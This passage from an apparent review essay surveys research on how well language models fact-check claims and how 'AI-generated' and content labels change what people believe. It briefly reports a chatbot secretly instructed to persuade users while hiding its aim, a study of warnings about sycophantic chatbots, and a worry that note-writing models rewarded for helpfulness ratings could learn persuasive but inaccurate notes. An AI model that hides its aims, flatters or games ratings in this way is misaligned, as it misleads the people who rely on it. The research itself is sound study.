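To judge whether a claim is true, a model has to find the right evidence and read it correctly. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, gave more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, the standard models' average F1 across the six verdicts was about 0.1–0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited any page.

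GPT-4o scored 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave it summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the right claim was among the top three results 96% of the time. The test therefore shows that a model can match a repeated rumour to an existing fact-check, which is useful because rumours come back, but not how it would judge a claim that nobody has checked yet.

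Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested how well models judge claims from evidence they are given. For each of 300 claims, every model received the same mix of relevant evidence and passages about other claims, and had to choose between "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". A model with 9 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) was right on 186 claims, or 62%. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. It chose "not enough information" far more often, and was no more accurate when it did decide. Running the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 correct answers.

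The sample included extra claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". Systems find these two verdicts hardest, so the scores would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of claims. Even with clear evidence, though, these models were not reliable. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages, the models and the more elaborate procedure described next still gave a definite verdict on 7–14% of claims, possibly from memory.

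In that procedure, two model calls propose quotations for and against the claim, and ordinary code checks that the quotations appear in the sources. A third call judges what each quotation establishes, with no information about which side proposed it, and code then works out the verdict. The procedure reached a verdict on only about half the claims, and 77–81% of those verdicts were right. A platform that used it would show fewer labels, and about one in five would still be wrong.

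Accuracy can be higher with live web search. On claims from the same collection, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 76.4% accuracy for a system built on small models, compared with 53.2% for GPT-4o with no evidence. Scores on older claims may be inflated, because models may have seen the claims and verdicts in training. Rothermel and colleagues found that performance drops on claims published after a model's training data ends. Testing on newer claims does not fully solve this problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that recent fact-checks often concern older facts, which a model can still recall from training.

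### Breaking news, other languages, images and satire

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories published within the previous day or so (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*). Each question was about a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and had five possible answers. Four chatbots scored above 90%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. The best systems' scores fell by 11–13% when they had to answer without the five options. BBC stories are easy to find online, so questions about local news would probably be harder.

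Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, against 89–91% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote good Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources gave different details. Across all languages, over 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source. A labeller may therefore be least reliable where there is little English-language coverage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested claims in Japanese under several conditions and concluded that no single score captures a model's ability to check facts.

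The most relevant result for misleading posts is that chatbots did much worse when questions contained false premises. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in some questions, much like asking "Which bridge closed in this morning's flood?" when there was no flood. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions fell to 19–70%, and the weakest accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Misleading posts often combine a false premise with a picture, so high scores on ordinary news questions are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would label them.

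Labelling an image can also require establishing when and where it was taken. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI note writer on X gave the wrong date for a 2025 protest video and later posted a correction. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok misjudged some images from the 2026 Middle East conflict and answered accurately on others by citing professional fact-checkers.

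Satire can lead an automatic labeller to mark an obvious joke as false or to use a satirical article as evidence. *Phare* (2025) tests for a related mistake by asking models serious questions that have satirical answers, such as what the second leading cause of death in the United States is, to which the satirical answer is yoga. A model fails if it repeats the joke as fact.

Human fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard, because they often disagree with each other. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), a study of requests to Grok and Perplexity on X, Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. On an earlier sample of 100 posts, the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time and with Grok 54.5% of the time.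 People mostly ask the chatbots about posts they doubt, so agreement on ordinary posts may be higher.

None of these fact-checking tests used a random sample of ordinary posts, so they don't give the false positive rate that a platform would need to know. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are wrong. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks that Rothermel and colleagues collected were about fully acceptable claims, so the researchers had language models write corrected versions of misleading claims to balance the benchmark.

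### Checking a single label

A reader can check a content label against the post and the labeller's sources, whereas a teacher usually cannot confirm an AI detector's flag. But if the labeller gives no sources, its verdict is no easier to check than a detector's score. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

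People may still disagree about a content label when they see the same evidence. A platform can measure this disagreement before it launches the label by asking several people to apply the codebook to the same posts. If they barely agree, the platform can rewrite the definition or drop the label. Detector companies have no comparable way to find out which human-written essays their tools misclassify as AI writing without first knowing who wrote them.

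### Proposals to label far more content

Forethought, a research non-profit, describes two much broader uses of machine labelling. In the first, which its *Design Sketches* (2025) calls "rhetoric highlighting", a tool in the browser or word processor would underline unsupported claims, selective quotations, misrepresented sources and emotionally loaded language, with a one-line explanation of each. The tool would identify the claims in a text and retrieve the passages the text cites, then look for problems and show only the most useful flags.

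Cost is one obstacle. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, and that the tool makes five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence. The tool would then use 3 million tokens an hour, which in December 2025 would have cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Sharing the results among many readers would make the tool much cheaper per reader.

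Disagreement may be a bigger obstacle for some flags. A tool can show readers the passage that an article misquotes, so they can judge the mismatch themselves. But three careful coders could not agree on emotive rhetoric, so flags for emotionally loaded language might reflect the tool's definition more than the text.

The second proposal, "community notes for everything", would add short notes to questionable claims anywhere on the web. AI systems would write the notes, and classifiers would predict which ones a broad consensus of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 cents per tweet-length post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

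Li and colleagues, by contrast, want human raters to make the final decision on every note, because they think public trust depends on who evaluates the notes. They also warn that a model trained to earn high helpfulness ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. Forethought's classifiers would have the same weakness if readers' ratings did not reflect accuracy. The classifiers would also publish some notes before anyone could object.

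Forethought expects the main obstacles to be social. Few people would go looking for such a tool, so it suggests building notes into platforms and browsers that people already use, or starting with journalists, peer reviewers and policy staff. It also warns that readers may trust distorted versions of the technology as well as good ones.

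## What people say they want, and what an “AI-generated” label does

Even an accurate label is useful only if readers notice it and draw the right conclusions from it. Most Americans say they want to know whether AI made what they see. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. In the survey, 76% rated it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text, and 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reports that 12% felt confident, but its headline misstates the main result because the Pew question did not mention labels. Someone can want to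 recognise AI content without trusting a platform's label to identify it.

Meltwater, which sells media monitoring to public relations teams, and the pollster YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 consumers in seven markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians demand AI labelling as trust concerns grow*). About 86% wanted AI-generated content disclosed (Daily Tribune, 2026). Respondents accepted AI-made entertainment (53%) and advertising (47%) more readily than AI-made news.

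Surveys disagree about how well people think they can spot AI content. In the Meltwater survey, 58% believed they could, while 87% worried that people in general would struggle (Daily Guardian, *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*). But 85% of 1,500 adults in five countries told the security company Malwarebytes that they could no longer tell real from AI-generated content, up from 66% a year earlier (Help Net Security, *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated*, 2026). The two companies surveyed different countries and worded their questions differently, and a security company benefits if people feel unsafe. Confidence may also be a poor measure of skill. In *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024), 40,765 people in 21 countries judged whether claims were true, and confident people did no better than unconfident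 ones.

### What people take the words to mean

Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) compared label wordings in five countries in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* Participants correctly associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with content made by AI. According to a summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), they took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead. "AI-generated" therefore suits a label meant to tell people how content was made, and "manipulated" suits one meant to warn them that content may mislead. Putting "manipulated" on a harmless AI picture implies that its maker meant to mislead people.

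People may understand "AI-generated" correctly and still expect the label to settle whether a picture is true. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Many liked the idea of labels, and one said that with them "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Half said they would think less of a picture with an AI label. A picture of a politician seemed to need a label and a picture of a pie did not, but participants could not agree on the cases in between, so most concluded that every AI picture should have one. Eighteen people cannot represent the public, but their reasoning shows how people who want to avoid being deceived come to want labels that say whether AI made a picture.

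Complaints about "AI slop" are mostly about quality. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase between January 2023 and October 2025. They sorted 305 of them under defects in the content, and one item could fall under several headings:

| Complaint | Posts and comments |
|---|---|
| Distorted bodies, faces or lettering | 108 |
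| Cruelty, abuse or other immoral scenes | 92 |
| Plots that make no sense | 63 |
| False or invented facts | 39 |
| Not made by a human | 35 |

Some in the last group rejected AI content whatever its quality. One approved of an AI picture's message but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Others enjoyed AI videos, praised "high-quality" slop, or argued that "slop" should not include work that a person had put real effort into. The sample contains only people who used the phrase "AI slop", mostly in forums devoted to the subject, so the counts don't measure public opinion. They do suggest that a filter based on origin labels would remove AI videos that some users like and keep equally poor videos made by people.

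### Labels on text

*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested the effect of an origin label by showing 4,976 participants the same news headlines with or without one. Participants found labelled headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The researchers traced this to participants' assumption that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole text without human involvement.

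A general drop in belief does not help people tell true from false. Researchers call that ability discernment and often measure it as belief in true items minus belief in false ones. Suppose readers believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, a gap of 30 points. If a label lowers both figures by 5 points, readers believe fewer headlines of both kinds, but the gap is still 30 points.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested whether the label changes people's opinions as well as lowering their belief in the content. In mid-2024 they showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point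 scale and slightly lowered interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

Before participants read the article, Wang and colleagues also gave a random half of them a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The published estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Part of the penalty may therefore have come from unfamiliarity with AI, and that part could have faded since the study, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

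Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a random third that an expert AI model had written it and another third that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label. The margin of error ran from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 2.0, so a small effect remains possible. The label also did not significantly change how accurate participants rated the message or how willing they were to share it.

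Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people hold firm views, so the messages had a good chance of persuading readers and the label had a good chance of reducing that effect. But the words "expert AI model" may have reassured some readers, and the messages relied on evidence and reasoning that people could judge for themselves. Labels can matter more when readers have to trust the author. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer, but the difference disappeared when they knew the source. The review finds that AI-labelled messages often persuade less than the same messages under a human name, though sometimes only slightly.

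Newer experiments have tested labels on conversations with chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot secretly instructed to win them over. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent AI label in the EU's official design, on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

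| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no measurable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect larger than 3.7 points. In the second group, 97.8% of participants remembered the label afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. But 98–99% of every group, including the one without a notice, knew that they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. The instructions in the third notice did give them new information and cut the persuasion roughly in half, though this notice is closer to a content label because it explains what the chatbot was trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their result may not apply to a social media feed, where people often do not know whether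 AI made a post.

Stronger notices do not always weaken a chatbot's influence either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment comparing a basic AI disclosure with warnings that the chatbot tended to flatter its users. The basic disclosure did not change how people saw the chatbot. The flattery warnings made people trust it a little less but had limited effect on how much they followed its advice.

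### Labels on images and the implied authenticity effect

Other experiments put labels on pictures instead of text. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested how labels affect people's judgments of both labelled and unlabelled pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six contained AI-made or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, and six contained real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, each person saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place.

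The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are), usually considered a small to medium effect. The "Misleading" label had about the same effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the words "AI-generated" had about half that effect, 0.14 standard deviations, in an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that included no real photographs.

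People who saw labels on some images also believed the unlabelled ones slightly more. The increase was 0.019 on the same scale, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect. This supports the implied authenticity effect that the MIT brief had predicted. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which could be chance. The difference between the two increases could also be chance, and the experiment was too small to settle whether labelling some images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes.

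Greater trust in real photographs was an improvement in this experiment because every photograph showed a real event. Belief in the fakes, labelled and unlabelled together, fell by about 0.04 on average, and belief in the photographs rose by 0.024, so discernment improved by about 0.06. The result would be worse on a platform that labels few fakes. If belief falls by 0.091 for each labelled fake and rises by 0.011 to 0.019 for each unlabelled one, labels reduce total belief in fakes only when they cover more than about one fake in nine to one in six. That assumes the increase for unlabelled fakes stays the same when labels are rarer, which the experiment did not test. The sample was also good at using the internet and young, with only 0.5% of participants aged 65 or older.

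Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a design that, unlike Pawelczyk and colleagues', could test what happens when a real photograph accompanies a false claim, like the old flood picture with the new caption. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts, six for each combination of AI-made or human-made picture and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all 12 AI pictures, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

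| Picture | Claim | How the labels affected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | More correct answers |
| AI-made | True | Fewer correct answers |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct answers |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

The gain in the first row was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But the labels also led them to doubt more true claims with AI pictures and accept more false claims with human-made ones. In the flood example, the label would help people reject the generated picture of a flood that never happened, but it would also make them more likely to believe the old photograph and to doubt the resident who illustrated a real flood with AI.

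To combine these gains and losses, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard measure of discernment called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of true claims that people accept) − z(share of false claims that people accept),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell true from false at all. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. For someone who leans neither towards belief nor towards doubt, those values correspond to about 59% and 58% correct answers. The loss is only just statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that labels failed to help overall than that they did much harm. The researchers also had to rewrite captions to get enough true posts with AI pictures, and those posts may have looked unusual.

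A smaller laboratory study suggests that people respond to a label even when it contradicts the picture. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people who looked at real and AI-made faces with a correct label, a wrong label or none. Brain responses to real and AI-made faces did not clearly differ, but changed with the label. Wrong labels produced a signal that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees. The study did not ask whether people believed a claim, and 30 participants are too few to establish much alone.

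### Why the experiments disagree

Two other experiments add to the apparent contradictions. In the first, more than 400 people judged science posts on social media, and an AI label made false posts more credible and true ones less credible, The Debrief reported. In the second, part of a 21-country survey, Lesher and colleagues put an AI label on the last claim each person saw, which was always true and written by a human. People recognised 55% of these claims as true, compared with 56% of true claims in general. Among people who expected AI to improve their lives, 59% got the labelled claim right, against 52% of those who did not, although the two groups were about equally good at judging claims overall. A label's average effect can therefore be near zero even when some people trust labelled content more and others trust it less.

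The table compares the experiments that measured belief or perceived accuracy. "Not tested" means that the researchers did not label items of that kind.

| Experiment | Labelled items | Belief in false items | Belief in true items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Fell | Fell |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with AI pictures | Fell | Fell |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI pictures of news events | Fell | Not tested |
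| Lesher and colleagues | Short written claims | Not tested | About the same |
| Science posts, as reported by The Debrief | Social media posts | Rose | Fell |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers labelled true items. In the German experiment, every AI picture showed an event that never happened and every photograph showed a real one, so distrusting labelled pictures was the right strategy and the label looked effective. Höltervennhoff and colleagues made half the posts true and half false for each kind of picture, so the same strategy produced mistakes. An origin label gave no clue to truth in their study, though it might on a real platform.

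Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Wang and colleagues found lower perceived accuracy but unchanged support for the policy among the same people reading the same article. Readers can doubt an article's reliability and still keep their opinion, or accept an argument whatever its source. That explains only part of the difference between Altay and Gilardi's result and that of Gallegos and colleagues, because Gallegos and colleagues found no change in perceived accuracy either. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Li and Yang also found no change in perceived accuracy when they tested labels on accurate and inaccurate articles.

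The difference between text and pictures may help explain the remaining gap. An "AI-generated" label bears directly on whether a picture records an event, but a written argument can be sound whoever wrote it. This fits the clear effect on pictures in Germany and the weaker or missing effects on policy messages. It does not fit Altay and Gilardi's headlines, perhaps because a headline makes a claim without any reasoning for readers to check. None of these experiments compared the same claim as text and as a picture, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

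Readers may also respond differently to labels worded "AI-generated", "generated by ChatGPT" and "an expert AI model", and some want to know why somebody used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to generated news images when told that using AI protected someone's privacy than when told that it saved money. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs.

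Political content seems to explain less. Labels lowered belief in mostly political pictures in Germany, and in posts ranging from politics to lifestyle news in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study. They did not change persuasion on Gallegos and colleagues' four policies or on the 60 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Strong political loyalties could still change the result. Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided clearly partisan posts, and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that were not highly polarised.

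### What people gain from knowing the origin

People ask for origin labels largely to avoid deception, yet the labels often make them more doubtful without making them better at telling true from false. Supporters can reply that people are entitled to know how what they read or watch was made, even if knowing doesn't change their beliefs. By that standard labels can work very well. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, AI had written every message, but only 31% of people who saw no label thought so, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. But labels inform people only if they are accurate, as 89.3% of those who saw a false label naming a human expert believed it.

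People also want the information for reasons unrelated to truth. In the focus groups, some participants wanted to recognise the work of human artists, and others thought labels would correct unrealistic expectations of what the world looks like. YouGov found that 72% of Britons would be less likely to read an article partly written by a language model, while 3% would be more likely. For these readers, a label would work much like an ingredients list. Despite their own null result, Gallegos and colleagues say that one purpose of disclosure rules may be to help people make informed choices about what to read.

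It is less clear how far people act on such preferences. Altay and Gilardi's participants were less willing to share labelled headlines, and Wang and colleagues' participants were less interested in the policy. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that when Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs, people understood that AI had made or edited the content and reported no change in how they would engage with it. All of these are intentions stated in surveys, and people may act differently while scrolling through a feed.

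*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. It also describes work by Rae, in which participants who believed AI had helped with a text rated its quality the same but thought its author less qualified and less hard-working. Readers may consider that a fair judgement of the author's effort, but it gives authors a reason to hide their use of AI.

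Many people in the focus groups said that seeing wrong labels would make them lose confidence in the whole system, and one demanded "zero error". They still favoured labels after discussing the mistakes, some because a flawed label seemed better than nothing. In the experiment that followed, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw wrong labels on a third of the posts kept using the labels to decide what was true.

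## Experiments with labels about the content

Few experiments have compared origin labels with content labels, and those that did mostly left out the posts on which the two would differ most.

### "AI-generated" against "false" and "misleading"

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of label. It reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post, with a caption and an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Participants rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. After some unrelated tasks, meant to draw their attention away from the label, they rated how much they believed the post's claim, for instance that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

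The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and 14 posts. One group saw no label, and each other group saw one of four labels in a small banner below the picture. The second, in December 2023, had 4,356 participants and 29 posts. Its label could describe the picture as AI-generated, as edited or digitally altered, or neither, and could also warn that the picture "could mislead people".

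| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| First | "Artificial" (edited or digitally altered) | about −0.20 |
| First | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| First | "False" (reviewed by fact-checkers) | −0.23 |
| Second | AI-generated | about −0.23 |
| Second | Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 |
| Second | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
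| Second | AI-generated and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| Second | Edited or digitally altered and could mislead people | −0.28 |

The figures marked "about" were calculated from averages that Wittenberg and colleagues published. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label had the weakest effect. The difference between it and "manipulated" was statistically significant, but the difference between it and "false" could be due to chance. In the second, the plain AI label lowered belief about as much as the plain warning. The two together lowered belief most, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

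The labels affected intentions to share differently. The "AI-generated" label lowered them by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment each reduced intentions to share, by about 0.19 standard deviations on average. The effects in the second experiment were smaller, and many were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Platforms that want people to stop sharing a fake therefore have some reason to prefer a label about the content.

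Participants also rated what they had learned from the labels. As expected, the AI label helped them most to understand how the picture was made. But in the second experiment they also found it more helpful than the "could mislead" warning for judging whether the post was true, even though the AI label only described the picture's origin.

That strategy worked because every picture was both AI-made and misleading. Any label that made people more doubtful would have looked like a success, even one applied at random. The experiments can't show how either label affects true posts, or false posts with real photographs. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which AI labels lowered belief in political posts even when the claims were true.

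A little arithmetic shows why this matters for the comparison. Suppose a label lowers belief by an amount *d* in every post that carries it, and that it appears on a share *s* of false posts and a share *t* of true ones. Average belief falls by *d* × *s* in false posts and by *d* × *t* in true ones, so discernment improves by

*d* × (*s* − *t*).

Wittenberg and colleagues measured only *d*, which was roughly 0.2 for both kinds of label. The rest depends on where the labels land:

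| Label | Share of false posts labelled | Share of true posts labelled | Gain in discernment if *d* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin label, where deceivers use AI much more than others | 50% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Origin label, where nearly everyone uses AI | 90% | 80% | 0.02 |
| Content label from a fairly accurate labeller | 90% | 5% | 0.17 |

The shares come from the earlier invented example of 1,000 posts. With these shares, a content label can do better overall without having the stronger effect on each reader, but it loses that advantage if the labeller is inaccurate. The formula assumes that a label lowers belief in true and false posts equally and has no effect on unlabelled posts. The two experiments could not test these assumptions.

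### Who issues the warning

Platforms also have to decide whose name to put on a content label. In *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2026) showed 1,018 Dutch participants false posts about climate change or immigration with AI-generated pictures. Each post carried an AI label, a fact-check label, a community note or nothing. Overall, the interventions did not differ significantly in how much they reduced belief in the picture or the claim. On immigration, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views.

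Weikmann and colleagues varied only the source of the label. All three versions identified the picture as AI-generated and the post as misleading, so the experiment did not compare origin labels with content labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues varied the wording in their German experiment and found little difference, but every labelled picture in both experiments was a fake.

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024), 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each rated eight posts, half of them false. The false posts carried a warning from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform, or no warning. All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts, and the AI tool's lowered it modestly more than the others. Its advantage came from people who distrusted news organisations, since the source made no difference among those who trusted them. Warnings from other users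 did not reduce people's intention to share.

Horne collected the data in May 2023, when fewer people had seen a chatbot make mistakes, and the AI warnings in the experiment were always right. An AI's reputation for objectivity helps when it is correct, but could also make its errors more persuasive.

### Fact checks by a language model

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which did make mistakes. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Below the headlines, one group saw ChatGPT's assessment, a second could click to reveal it, a third saw fact checks by people, and a control group saw nothing.

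ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did badly on the true headlines, calling three true, four false and 13 uncertain. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts the model's accuracy at 52%.

The ChatGPT checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points among those who had to see them, a drop that could be chance. Human fact checks raised it by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. The averages also hide two kinds of harm:

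- When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points.
- When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points.

The second effect may come from the model's phrasing. Its uncertain answers often began by conceding that the event was possible, which readers could easily take as mild support. Labellers that plan to write "no source confirms this" on breaking news risk the same effect, although only two false headlines in the experiment got an uncertain answer.

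DeVerna has since called that version of ChatGPT "now outdated", according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*. In a newer test, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and instructed it to start with a verdict and cite at least three sources. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with the chatbot and rated it again. One version of the chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and argued from a left-leaning viewpoint, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and a right-leaning viewpoint. In the first experiment people used both versions, and in the second they chose one.

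The chatbot was right about 85–91% of the false headlines and 80–91% of the true ones, depending on the version and the experiment. The table gives the average change in trust, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict "true" | Chatbot's verdict "false" | Chatbot's verdict "unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.96 / −1.02 | −0.63 / +0.19 |
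| False | +0.45 / +0.27 | −0.78 / −0.85 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

The older finding therefore holds only in part. A current model with search is right often enough to improve people's judgement overall, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 was not. But people still follow the model when it is wrong. A mistaken verdict of "false" lowered trust in a true headline as much as a correct "true" raised it. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust, and in the first experiment it did so even for true headlines, so it no longer seems to work as mild support.

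The chatbots' political slant mattered surprisingly little. Left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots both changed minds across party lines, and a mismatch between the user's politics and the chatbot's only slightly weakened the effect for true headlines that the user found politically uncongenial. This helps with correcting falsehoods, but it also means that a slanted labeller could sway people who don't share its politics.

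Several features of the design favored the chatbot. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and He and colleagues told the chatbot to consult such sites where possible, so it could often look up the answer. Participants had to exchange at least one message with it about each headline, which takes far more attention than reading a label in a feed. They also rated each headline twice, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. The searches cost about 48 cents per participant, or six cents per headline, which is within Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 cents for a note on a short post.

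A platform that displays only warnings would also lose the benefit of correct "true" verdicts. Suppose 5% of 10,000 posts are false and a labeller makes mistakes as often as the weaker detector in the earlier example, and so marks 450 false posts and 475 true ones. If each mark has the effect measured in the first experiment, the marked false posts lose 0.78 points of trust each, 351 in total, and the marked true posts lose 0.96 each, 456 in total. The warnings would reduce total trust in true posts more than in false ones, but the average false post would still lose much more than the average true post because there are far fewer false posts.

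### Whether people learn from the machine's verdicts

People who rely on a labeller may get worse at judging unlabelled posts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they used it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

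All the participants used the chatbot, so the decline could also come from boredom or from harder items in the later sessions. Each person judged only a handful of new items per session. The real items were genuine news and the fakes were AI-generated pairs of pictures and captions, so "fake" and "AI-made" meant the same thing in this test. Participants may have become worse at spotting generated pictures without becoming worse at checking claims. The researchers also removed six of their 55 items because the system had misjudged them, which leaves out the cases where relying on it would do the most harm.

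### Showing how well a text is supported

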